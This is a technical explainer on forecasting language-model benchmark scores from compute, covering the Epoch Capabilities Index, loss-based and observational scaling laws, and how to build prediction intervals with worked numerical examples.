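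The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. To show how much the mix matters, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates each model's capability from the tests in one field, such as mathematics, while keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index.

Saturation remains a problem too. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores show only that it is very difficult, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

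C is attractive for compute-based forecasts because it has no ceiling. Ho and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of training compute for three families of Llama models, with four models in each. Ten times the compute raised C by 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 units in the three families. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 differ by 0.56 units, so the effect of a tenfold increase ranged from half of that gap to about four-fifths of it. Saturation can't explain this variation, because the scale was built to avoid it.

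### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model by least squares and drew rough error bars by shifting one AI model's capability until the overall fit became 5% worse. These bars show which estimates are imprecise, but not the probability that the true value lies inside them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the switch to a Bayesian model to 4 November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) lists two advantages of the new method, better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models.

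A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown and narrows it with the data. The new version uses a beta likelihood, in which the standard deviation of a score around its expected value μ is

2σ_b·√(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is each benchmark's own noise at a score of 50%. The starting guess for a typical benchmark is 0.1, or ten points. A test with only 25 questions has that much noise, so a benchmark can't dominate the result just by being long. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are too easy or too hard for them.

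Before fitting, Epoch AI moves scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A small calculation shows the effect of the upper limit. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a σ_b of 0.1, a perfect score taken alone puts the most likely capability about 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty with a limit of 99%, 21 points with 99.9% and 23 points with 99.99%. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but the best models have the most scores of 100% and the fewest informative ones.

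The published range is a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 90% probability that the capability lies inside it. The interval accounts for noise in the scores and for uncertainty about the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and noise levels. It does not account for the possibility that the curves have the wrong shape, that capability can't be described by a single number, or that a developer trained on the test questions.

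The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty by construction, so other models' intervals describe their position relative to these two. An error in the estimated gap between the anchors can therefore shift the scores of models far from them. A model at 174 is 44 points above the lower anchor, more than twice the distance between the two. If the true gap were 5% larger than estimated and the model's underlying distance from the lower anchor stayed the same, its score would drop to about 172.

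These intervals also concern models that testers have already evaluated, so they are not prediction intervals for unreleased ones.

### Does the index have equal units?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The benchmark data can't establish this, because if the upper part of the scale were stretched and every benchmark's curve redrawn to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same. The data determine the order of the models, but the distances between them depend on the assumption that all benchmarks follow logistic curves that differ only in difficulty and slope. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all follow curves of this shape, and the scores are too sparse to distinguish a logistic curve from a slightly different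 one.

Even if each unit represented an equal gain in answering benchmark questions, it might not represent an equal gain in ability. Test writers design benchmarks for the models of their day, so the benchmarks change along with the models. In the data of Ho and colleagues, frontier progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Reasoning models, which arrived later that year, may account for much of this. However, newer benchmarks also require more multi-step reasoning, and a shift in the tests towards what the new models do best would produce a similar acceleration. The method for detecting acceleration is also prone to false positives. It detected acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none.

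The best reply is that a forecaster needs only a scale on which trends continue and a way to convert the result back into scores, which the index provides. The units of ability don't have to be equal. Epoch AI says that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. This reply supports forecasts of scores but gives little support to claims that AI progress is accelerating, because whether a trend curves depends on the units.

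The choice of scale still affects extrapolation. If three successive models have ECI values of 130, 140 and 150, a straight line predicts 160 for the next one. On a scale that doubles every five ECI points, the same values become 1, 4 and 16. A line through the last two predicts 28, which converts back to an ECI of only 154. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and ARC-AGI's slope, an ECI of 160 corresponds to a score of 74% and an ECI of 154 to 45%.

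Back-tests can show which scale is more useful for forecasting, even if nobody can say which is more correct, because each scale's forecast can be compared with the next model's actual score. Ho and colleagues ran a back-test on their own scale, with dates instead of compute on the horizontal axis. A straight line fitted to the frontier models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the scores of the following year's frontier models.

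## Pooling models, benchmarks and intermediate measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes better use of existing scores, but it adds no frontier models with known training compute. To try to make up for the shortage of such models, some forecasters predict the loss first and convert it into a score. Others fit many model families together, or treat many benchmarks as measurements of a few underlying abilities. All of these methods bring in more data, but they require an assumption about how the extra data relate to the target model.

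### Forecasting through loss

A two-step forecast uses one curve to predict loss from compute and a second to convert loss into a score. Among small models, loss falls as compute increases even while scores are no better than guessing, so the first curve can be fitted to models that a direct fit of score to compute would have to leave out. The method assumes that models with the same loss get the same score, whatever their size.

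Each step has its own error. If L is the loss that the large model eventually reaches, the error in its forecast score is approximately

g′(L) × (error in the forecast loss) + (error of g at L)

where g′(L) is the slope of the second curve. Suppose that a fall of 0.1 in loss raises the score by 8 points, that the loss forecast misses by 0.05, and that the second curve misses by 3 points. The loss error is then worth 4 points. If both errors push the score the same way, the forecast is off by 7 points, and if they push in opposite directions, it is off by 1. If 4 and 3 points are instead the standard deviations of two independent errors, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points. The slope is steepest in the middle of the score range, so loss errors do most damage where the benchmark is most informative.

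Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, measured both errors separately. They trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of two larger models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The larger models used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the small model that used the most. Their intermediate measure was the loss on the correct answers to each benchmark's questions. Across eight multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model.

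The table shows the errors on five tasks for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of the true values. Bhagia and colleagues excluded the last two tasks from their main set of eight because the measurements were noisy.

| Task | Error in loss (%) | Error in score from the true loss (%) | Error in score from both steps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
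| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 11.4 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 4.5 | 23.7 | 8.9 |

On ARC-Challenge, the first step predicted too high a loss and the second too low a score, so the errors added up. On Social IQa, the predicted loss was also too high, but the second step predicted too high a score, which cancelled much of the error. The BoolQ forecast was off by only 1.8%, though each step had a larger error. A good final forecast is therefore weak evidence that either step is accurate, and the errors may not cancel for the next model.

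Bhagia and colleagues suggest a way to spot unreliable tasks in advance. They measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest small model, and found a correlation of 0.82 between this fluctuation and the second step's error across ten tasks. But Winogrande has by far the largest value of both, and the correlation among the other nine tasks is only about 0.33.

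The second step also has less data than it seems to, because the roughly 1,400 checkpoints that Bhagia and colleagues used to fit it came from only 16 training runs. They also added an artificial point where a loss of zero gives a score of 100%, because the fit sometimes failed on noisy tasks. That point helps determine the upper part of the curve, where the small models have no scores.

### One step or two

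Researchers disagree about whether forecasts are better when they predict loss first and then accuracy from loss. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error exceeded 30 points. In tests by Krajewski and colleagues, however, direct formulas missed by an average of 2.0 points or less, while two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 points with a straight line as the second curve and 4.7 with an S-curve. They attribute the larger two-step misses to errors compounding across the steps.

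Krajewski and colleagues had dozens of training budgets at a fixed ratio of data to model size and extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude, whereas Bhagia and colleagues had four model sizes, varied the ratio, and extrapolated much further. An error above 30 points probably reflects one badly constrained formula more than a weakness of direct forecasting in general.

Choosing a formula for the second curve is also difficult. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that power laws from loss to error rate can't represent weak models that score at chance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids choosing a formula by training a neural network to predict accuracy. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves. However, its inputs include the model's accuracy from earlier in training, so it can't forecast the scores of a model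 whose training hasn't started.

For frontier models, the bigger problem is that loss and benchmark score may not stay linked. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment can completely alter the trend. In the later experiments with very small models, Lourie and colleagues argue that models with equal loss have similar capabilities, even with different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Changing the data breaks the link, and an outsider comparing companies can't keep the data fixed the way a developer can across a series of small models. Reinforcement learning weakens the link further because it raises scores without changing the pretraining loss.

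### Observational scaling laws

Outsiders can also use data from the many models that developers have already released. Fitting a single curve to all of them assumes that every developer uses compute equally efficiently. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a way to pool about 100 public models without this assumption. Their main analysis used 77 base models (models with no training after pretraining) from 21 families, such as Llama 2.

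They first reduced eight benchmarks to a few abilities with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, and each further component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains. The first explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. With a single ability A, their model is

A = θ·log10(C) + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·A

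where C is training compute and p is the score on the target benchmark. Every family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. All families share α and β, so every model helps to estimate how ability translates into a score.

Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute. Ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 in Llama 2 but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older family from Meta. R² was at least 0.94 in the families shown, but a high R² is easy to get with few points, and Llama 2's value of 1.00 comes from three models.

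To test extrapolation, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and held out the other 30. For two of their four main tasks, both in arithmetic, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that. The typical error was 11 to 35 points with compute alone and 6 to 11 points with the abilities. They published their formulas in May 2024, then tested them on 20 models released over the following months. The ability-based forecasts extrapolated well to these models too.

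This comparison gives the abilities an advantage, because Ruan and colleagues calculated them from the held-out models' own scores on standard benchmarks. They also fitted curves to weaker models to predict how stronger ones would perform on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. These predictions again used the stronger models' own scores, this time on simpler tests such as HumanEval, and did not use compute. The typical error was 1.5 points for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The result is good evidence that relations between tests carry over from weaker models to stronger ones, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast GPT-4's scores before OpenAI trained it.

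To forecast an untested model's score, a forecaster needs θ and ν for its family and can estimate them only from models in that family. A developer with several smaller models in the same family might estimate both. For a company's first model with a new recipe, the forecaster has to guess, and the slopes for Llama 2 and OPT differ by a factor of four.

### Later work on shared abilities

Newer data confirm that scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models had in common. When the researchers hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points.

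They also simulated new releases by predicting the scores of each of 27 models, using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures count the known scores as predictions with zero error, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. For a model with 25 scores, ten of them known, the reported median is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. The result for one known score is barely affected, and it is the closest to a forecast made before release.

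*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates family differences and shared abilities together. But compute may not drive all the abilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026) found that three components explained about 95% of the variation in a much larger collection of open models, and only the first clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues had reported that the second and third also generally rose with compute within model families. Either way, a benchmark that depends heavily on the second and third components will be harder to forecast from compute.

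### Prescriptive scaling

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested about 2,400 more. Most are fine-tuned versions of fewer base models. They assign each version its base model's pretraining compute, so all versions of Llama 3 8B have the same compute value.

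Their curve is a sigmoid in log compute with a fitted floor and ceiling. It estimates the 98th percentile of scores rather than the average, so only 2% of models with the same compute should score above it. They preferred this to the highest score because single models can be misleading. For example, one fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version scored 8%.

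Least squares can't fit a percentile, so Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss. If r is a model's score minus the curve's value, the loss is 0.98 × r for a model above the curve and 0.02 × |r| for one below. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total loss by 0.98 times the rise for each model above it and increases it by 0.02 times the rise for each model below. These changes balance when 2% of the models are above the curve. Zhang and colleagues also smoothed the corner in the loss at r = 0, which makes the fit easier to compute.

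To see whether the curves hold for later models, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted each curve to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. The table shows averages over the three tests and six benchmarks.

| Curve | Pinball loss in the next period | Calibration error in the next period |
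| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, ignoring compute | 0.00623 | 3.6% |
| Separate constant for each compute range | 0.00500 | 2.8% |
| Flexible spline | 0.00492 | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 0.00493 | 2.2% |

The spline can take almost any rising shape, so its near-tie with the sigmoid suggests that the sigmoid's shape is adequate within this range. The loss values are harder to interpret because much of the total comes from ordinary models far below the boundary. A model 20 points below the curve adds 0.004, so a loss of 0.00493 doesn't mean that the curve typically misses by half a point.

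The calibration error is the difference between the share of models below the curve and the intended 98%. It averages 2.2 percentage points, which is large for a curve meant to leave only 2% of models above it. When too many models fall below the curve, the error can't exceed two points, because the share can't exceed 100%. An average above two therefore means that in some cases more than 4% of models score above the curve, over twice the intended share. Ignoring compute altogether gives an error of 3.6 points, so compute helps, though less than one might expect.

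For four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, coverage in the next period stayed within two points of the target, but mathematics scores kept improving. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score a 13-billion-parameter model could attain on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% over the period their combined data cover. The boundary on this benchmark advanced mainly at the high-compute end, which matters most for frontier forecasts.

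The stability of the other benchmarks provides little evidence about larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only where the compute ranges of the two periods overlapped, "to avoid extrapolation", so they did not test forecasts for a model larger than all the others. The restriction makes sense for their question, which was whether new models do better than old ones with the same compute.

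There are also few data points for the largest models. Among base models with at least ten fine-tuned versions in a period, those with about 70 billion parameters had 52 versions in the first period, then 26, 14 and 10. In the last period, Llama 3 8B alone had 197. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 60 times that of the largest training runs in this group, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Even within the tested range, the largest errors were concentrated in a few groups with medium to high compute.

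Zhang and colleagues also looked at a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed. Scores on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not.

### What a thousand small models add

To see what a large pool can contribute, suppose a forecaster adds 1,000 models to the six-model example. The added models are evenly spaced between 23.0 and 24.0 on the log compute axis and have the same independent scatter around the true curve as the original six. The table gives the standard error of the fitted curve as a multiple of that scatter. In the last two rows, the fit allows the slope to change at 24.0.

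| Fit | Standard error at 23.5 | Standard error at 26.5 | Forecast weight of the largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line, 6 models | 0.54 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Straight line, 1,006 models | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Slope may change, 6 models | 0.55 | 1.61 | 1.27 |
| Slope may change, 1,006 models | 0.03 | 1.34 | 1.07 |

In the middle of the small models' range, the extra data make the curve about 17 times more precise, whichever fit the forecaster uses. At 26.5, the benefit depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If the forecaster assumes a straight line throughout, the small models determine the slope and the standard error falls by almost three quarters. But the forecast barely responds to the large models, even if their scores have started to level off. If the fit allows the slope to change, the thousand small models reduce the standard error by only a sixth, and a one-point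 error in the largest model's score moves the forecast by more than a point.

Real pools contain less information than this because many of their models are related. By the formula for correlated families, 197 versions of one base model with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information about an average as two independent models. Zhang and colleagues found a similar redundancy when they chose which models to test. A well-chosen subset with about 20% of the pool's combined model size gave nearly the same boundaries, and for GPQA 5% was enough. Their procedure starts with models at the two ends of the compute range and, where possible, adds some near the middle of the curve.

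## Building a prediction interval

The standard errors for the thousand small models measure only the uncertainty in the fitted curve. A prediction interval also includes the scatter of individual models around that curve. For a straight line fitted to six points, a forecaster can calculate both by hand.

### Three layers for the straight line

The calculation starts from the residual standard deviation. With SSR for the sum of squared residuals, it is

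s = √(SSR / (n − 2)) = √(5.09 / 4) = 1.13 points

The divisor is four because two parameters, a and b, are estimated from the six scores. The number of scores minus the number of estimated parameters is called the degrees of freedom.

If the line were exactly right and the scatter around it were normally distributed, 95% of new models would score within 1.96 standard deviations of the line, or 2.2 points. At 26.5 that gives a range of 84.8% to 89.2%. This band has the same width everywhere, so it doesn't account for error in the slope, which matters more the further out the forecast goes.

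The forecast weights gave a multiplier of 1.15 for the line's own standard error at 26.5. An equivalent formula shows where it comes from:

s × √(1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx) = 1.13 × √(0.17 + 1.16) = 1.30 points

The 0.17 comes from uncertainty about the line's average height and the 1.16 from uncertainty about its slope. Because s is estimated with four degrees of freedom, the multiplier increases from 1.96 to 2.78, based on Student's t distribution. The 95% confidence interval for the curve is therefore 87.0 ± 3.6.

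The prediction interval combines the scatter with the uncertainty about the line, which adds a 1 under the root:

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx)

With the example's numbers, the interval is 87.0 ± 2.78 × 1.13 × 1.52, or 87.0 ± 4.8, which runs from 82.3% to 91.8%. Uncertainty in the slope contributes half of the variance, the scatter of single models 43%, and uncertainty in the average height 7%. The same formula gives ± 3.4 points in the middle of the data and ± 5.9 at 27.5. The interval widens with distance from the middle only because the slope is uncertain. At 27.5 it runs from 97.6% to 109.4%, so most of it lies above the maximum score of 100%.

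### How well six residuals measure the noise

Six scores are too few to estimate the size of the scatter precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.7 to 3.2 points. The t multiplier accounts for this uncertainty on average over many data sets, but the prediction interval is too narrow when the residuals happen to be unusually small.

That may well have happened in the example, since sampling noise alone on a 198-question test is about 3.2 points at a score of 71%. If the forecaster uses 3.2 as the known scatter, the prediction interval becomes 87.0 ± 9.6, or 77.5% to 96.6%. It is twice as wide as before, even though the line and the six scores have not changed. Knowing how noisy the test is matters much more here than choosing between the normal and the t multiplier.

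Uncertainty in the compute figures, which can move this forecast by several points, is still missing from both versions.

### The same six scores under other curves

For the logit fit, the forecaster applies the same formula to the log-odds and converts the endpoints back into percentages. At 26.5, the fitted log-odds are 1.556 and the half-width is 0.194, so the interval runs from 1.362 to 1.750, or from 79.6% to 85.2%. The two S-curves with fixed floors and ceilings work the same way with rescaled log-odds. The last column of the table gives the probability that the new model scores above 85%.

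| Curve | Forecast at 26.5 (%) | 95% prediction interval (%) | Chance of exceeding 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear fit | 87.0 | 82.3 to 91.8 | 85% |
| Logit fit | 82.6 | 79.6 to 85.2 | 3% |
| S-curve, floor 25, ceiling 100 | 89.3 | 78.3 to 95.3 | 86% |
| S-curve, floor 25, ceiling 80 | 77.6 | 75.6 to 78.8 | 0% |

The S-curve with a ceiling of 80% forecasts a score of 77.6%, which is below both the linear and the logit intervals. The probability of a score that low or lower is about 0.3% under the linear fit and about 0.6% under the logit fit. But this S-curve is typically within about a point of the observed scores, so a forecaster has no good reason to consider such a low score that unlikely.

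The S-curve with the lower ceiling has the narrowest interval of the four because its forecast is close to the ceiling, where large changes in log-odds barely move the score, and because the calculation treats the ceiling as known. If the true ceiling is 90%, the interval is badly wrong.

### From an interval to a decision

Suppose a developer has promised extra security for any model that scores above 85% on this test, and the measures take months to install. The developer needs the probability that the next model will exceed 85%. Under the line, the forecast is 1.18 standard errors above the threshold:

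(87.0 − 85) / (1.13 × 1.52) = 1.18

Under the linear fit, the threshold is 1.18 standard errors below the forecast. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom puts 85% of its probability below 1.18, so the chance of exceeding the threshold is 85%. Under the logit fit, the threshold is 2.56 standard errors above the forecast, and the chance is 3%. The probabilities differ this much, even though the forecasts are only 4.4 points apart, because the threshold falls between them and both intervals are narrow. With the scatter set to 3.2 points, the probability under the linear fit drops to 66%.

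Whether the disagreement matters depends on how much worse it is to be caught without the measures than to install them early. If it is ten times as bad, the developer should install them whenever the probability exceeds 10%. Only the line gives a probability above that threshold. A developer who is unsure which curve is right can average the two probabilities, and a weight of only 9% on the line raises the average above 10%. If being caught without the measures is only twice as bad as installing them early, the choice of curve matters much more, because the line would need a weight of 57% to justify early installation.

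### Averaging over curves

A forecaster can treat the curve as one more unknown by giving each candidate a weight and mixing their predictive distributions. The variance of the mixture is

average variance within curves + variance of the forecasts between curves

With equal weights on the four curves in the table, the chance of a score above 85% is 44%, and the middle 95% of the mixture runs from about 76.5% to 93.3%. This range is 17 points wide, compared with 9.5 points for the line alone.

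Equal weights are arbitrary. Akaike weights are instead calculated from the data and are proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference in AIC from the best curve. They put 46% on the logit fit, 38% on the line, 15% on the S-curve with a ceiling of 80% and 1% on the remaining curve. With these weights, the chance of exceeding 85% is about 35%. The 1% weight may be unreliable, however, because it depends on residuals that are probably smaller than the real noise.

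Averaging over the candidate curves accounts for disagreement among them, but not for the possibility that the real relation has a shape nobody included or that a change in training methods shifts the whole curve.

### Curves without a simple formula

The hand calculation works because each of the four fits is a straight line on some scale. For a curve with a fitted floor or ceiling, forecasters often use the delta method. They calculate J, the list of derivatives of the forecast with respect to each fitted parameter, and combine it with Σ, the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates:

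variance of the forecast ≈ Jᵀ Σ J

An error in a parameter changes the forecast by roughly the error times the forecast's derivative with respect to that parameter. Σ gives the size of the errors and shows which ones tend to cancel. For a straight line, this calculation reproduces the standard error of 1.30 exactly.

For other curves, this method is approximate and always gives a symmetric interval. For the S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, with scatter included, it gives 81.1% to 97.6%. Converting the endpoints instead gives 78.3% to 95.3%. The approximation gets worse near a ceiling and when the data hardly constrain a parameter, and both conditions usually hold when the ceiling is fitted.

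Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) used the delta method in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* for CLIP and MaMMUT, two kinds of model that learn from images and their captions. They modelled the error rate on ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, as a power law with a fitted floor. They forecast an accuracy of 79.6% for a CLIP model trained on 12.8 billion image–text pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.8% to 80.4%. An earlier model of this kind had scored 79.2%, which is inside the interval.

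For a MaMMUT model with the same number of training pairs, the interval was 81.5% to 82.6%. The researchers trained and released a MaMMUT model of that size, and it scored 80.3%, more than a point below the lower limit.

Some of this may be due to repeated data. Both models were trained on each of about 1.4 billion pairs roughly nine times, while the forecasts assumed little or no repetition. The intervals are also confidence intervals for the curve, so they include only uncertainty in the fitted parameters and leave out the scatter of a single training run. Nezhurina and colleagues fitted the curve to the run with the lowest error at each compute level, which hides some of the scatter that a new run would have.

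### Resampling the data

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with repeated fitting. The forecaster draws six models at random from the six, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The forecaster then fits the curve to this new data set, records the forecast, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recorded forecasts is a confidence interval for the curve. To get a prediction interval, the forecaster adds a randomly drawn residual to each forecast before taking the middle 95%.

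Bootstrapping works poorly with so few models. A third of the resamples leave out the largest model, which has the most weight in the forecast. About 2% contain only one or two different models, so the line either fits them perfectly or cannot be fitted.

Another version of the bootstrap keeps all six compute values and resamples the residuals. Least squares makes the residuals as small as possible, so this version underestimates the line's standard error, giving 1.06 points instead of 1.30. It also has no equivalent of the t multiplier. Without a correction, the interval for the curve is roughly ± 2.1 points, compared with ± 3.6 from the formula. Both versions refit the same type of curve every time, so bootstrapping a line never produces a forecast that bends.

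### The Chinchilla intervals

A well-known scaling study shows how a bootstrap can go wrong without anyone noticing. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used more than 400 training runs to work out how developers should divide compute between model size and training data. Their result is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained according to it. One of their three methods fitted the formula

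loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. It implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power a, where a = β / (α + β). They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data for 240 runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure, then resampled those runs 4,000 times and refitted the formula each time. The standard error of *a* was 0.018, which makes an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or about 50 times the width originally reported. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 runs.

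The cause was that the original fit averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the optimiser, the routine that searches for the best parameters, stop too early. It also stopped early on every bootstrap resample, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting values, and the reported interval mostly reflected that lack of movement. The point estimates were also off. They implied that the best use of compute was about 70 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself was trained with 20, and Besiroglu and colleagues recovered that ratio with a proper fit.

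In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) later automatically extracted the data from the same figure and got a bootstrap interval about 0.045 wide. They got the narrow interval again when they started each refit from already fitted parameters.

Even when the optimiser runs to the end, very different forecasts can fit the data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same five-parameter formula to four published sets of training runs. For each set, they searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

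Some of that spread came from poor optimisation, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. To separate this part of the spread from the rest, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates a lower limit for the fitting error in each box, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. On synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75.

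A straight line has much less of this ambiguity. Every line whose sum of squared residuals is within 1% of the minimum gives a forecast between 86.8% and 87.3% at 26.5, whereas forecasts from equally good fits with a fitted ceiling can differ by more than nine points. Reporting the highest and lowest forecasts among all good fits shows this spread. But that range has no stated coverage, because its width depends on how much worse than the best fit the others are allowed to be.

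### Bayesian fitting and model families

A Bayesian fit begins with a starting range for each unknown, called its prior. To forecast a score, a computer repeatedly draws a set of parameters from the distribution updated with the data, then draws a new score around the resulting curve. With uninformative priors on the line's two coefficients and the scatter, the six-model example gives exactly the same interval as before, 82.3% to 91.8%.

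Bayesian fitting helps because it lets the forecaster add outside information, such as a lower limit on the noise, calculated from the number of questions, or a likely range for the ceiling, taken from an audit. Without such information, it doesn't make an interval more reliable. The six scores would barely change a prior on the ceiling, so the forecast would depend mostly on that prior. That is acceptable if readers can see the prior and try another one.

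*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* builds prediction intervals that allow for differences between model families. Each family has its own level on four skills, which stand for mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's skills are its family's levels plus a contribution from the model's size and training data:

skills = family levels + β × (log size, log tokens, log size × log tokens)

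A weighted sum of the skills gives the expected score μ on each benchmark, through an S-curve with a fixed floor for guessing. The observed score follows a beta distribution with variance

μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

where φ is larger for benchmarks on which scores stay closer to their expected values. The fit used 285 models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks.

To predict a new model's score, the program draws a set of fitted parameters from their approximate distribution. It next draws the family's skill levels, given the scores of the family's other models, and then a score from the beta distribution. It repeats this many times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the scores. This interval reflects the main sources of uncertainty, including the parameters, the family and the individual model.

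The researchers withheld about ten models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2-72B, and report that nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed scores, but they don't give the exact share. Most of the intervals' width came from the scatter of individual scores, and little came from estimation error. In the six-model example, by contrast, more than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the line. The difference arises because the larger data set has hundreds of models and the forecasts stay within its range of model sizes. Each withheld model had smaller relatives in the data, and other models of 70 billion parameters or more remained in the fit. The intervals were widest on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, where scores followed model size least closely.

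A harder test also excluded all other models from the withheld models' families. The average error was then 7.1 points, compared with 14.2 for a curve based on compute alone and 4.8 for a simpler baseline that used compute and family differences. The intervals for the framework's parameters were also sometimes too narrow. In simulations where the assumed model was true, 95% intervals for some of the weights linking skills to benchmarks covered the right value only 72% of the time.

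### Bands that hold something fixed

Some published bands are narrow because the calculation assumes that part of the model is known. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) illustrate extrapolation with synthetic training runs and a 90% band that widens with distance from the data. The band is for the average logarithm of the excess loss (the loss above its floor). Because they take both the floor and the power law as given, they can fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and use the formula for a line's confidence interval. They note that estimating the floor would add uncertainty. The same applies to estimating the ceiling of a benchmark score.

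An interval can also describe the average forecast error rather than a future score. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained image models on seven data sets. They fitted four formulas for accuracy to runs of up to 50 million image presentations and used them to forecast runs of up to 400 million. To get intervals, they resampled the larger runs 10,000 times and recalculated the average forecast error each time, without refitting the formulas.

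On ImageNet, the formula proposed by Barseghyan and colleagues had an average error of 0.8 points on the runs used for fitting and 9.5 points on the larger ones. The 95% interval for the second figure was 6.2 to 12.9 points. This interval describes how much the average error depends on which large runs were in the test, and is not a range for the next model's score. They state that it leaves out uncertainty from fitting and from the random seed, which sets the starting point of a training run. They trained every model with a single seed, so nobody could estimate the seed's effect from their data.

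The twelvefold rise in error on ImageNet is a more useful warning for forecasters than the interval. All the formulas for the six-model example estimate the scatter from residuals inside the data range. A forecaster who did the same with this formula on ImageNet would have produced a range that was far too narrow.

### Why conformal guarantees stop at the edge of the data

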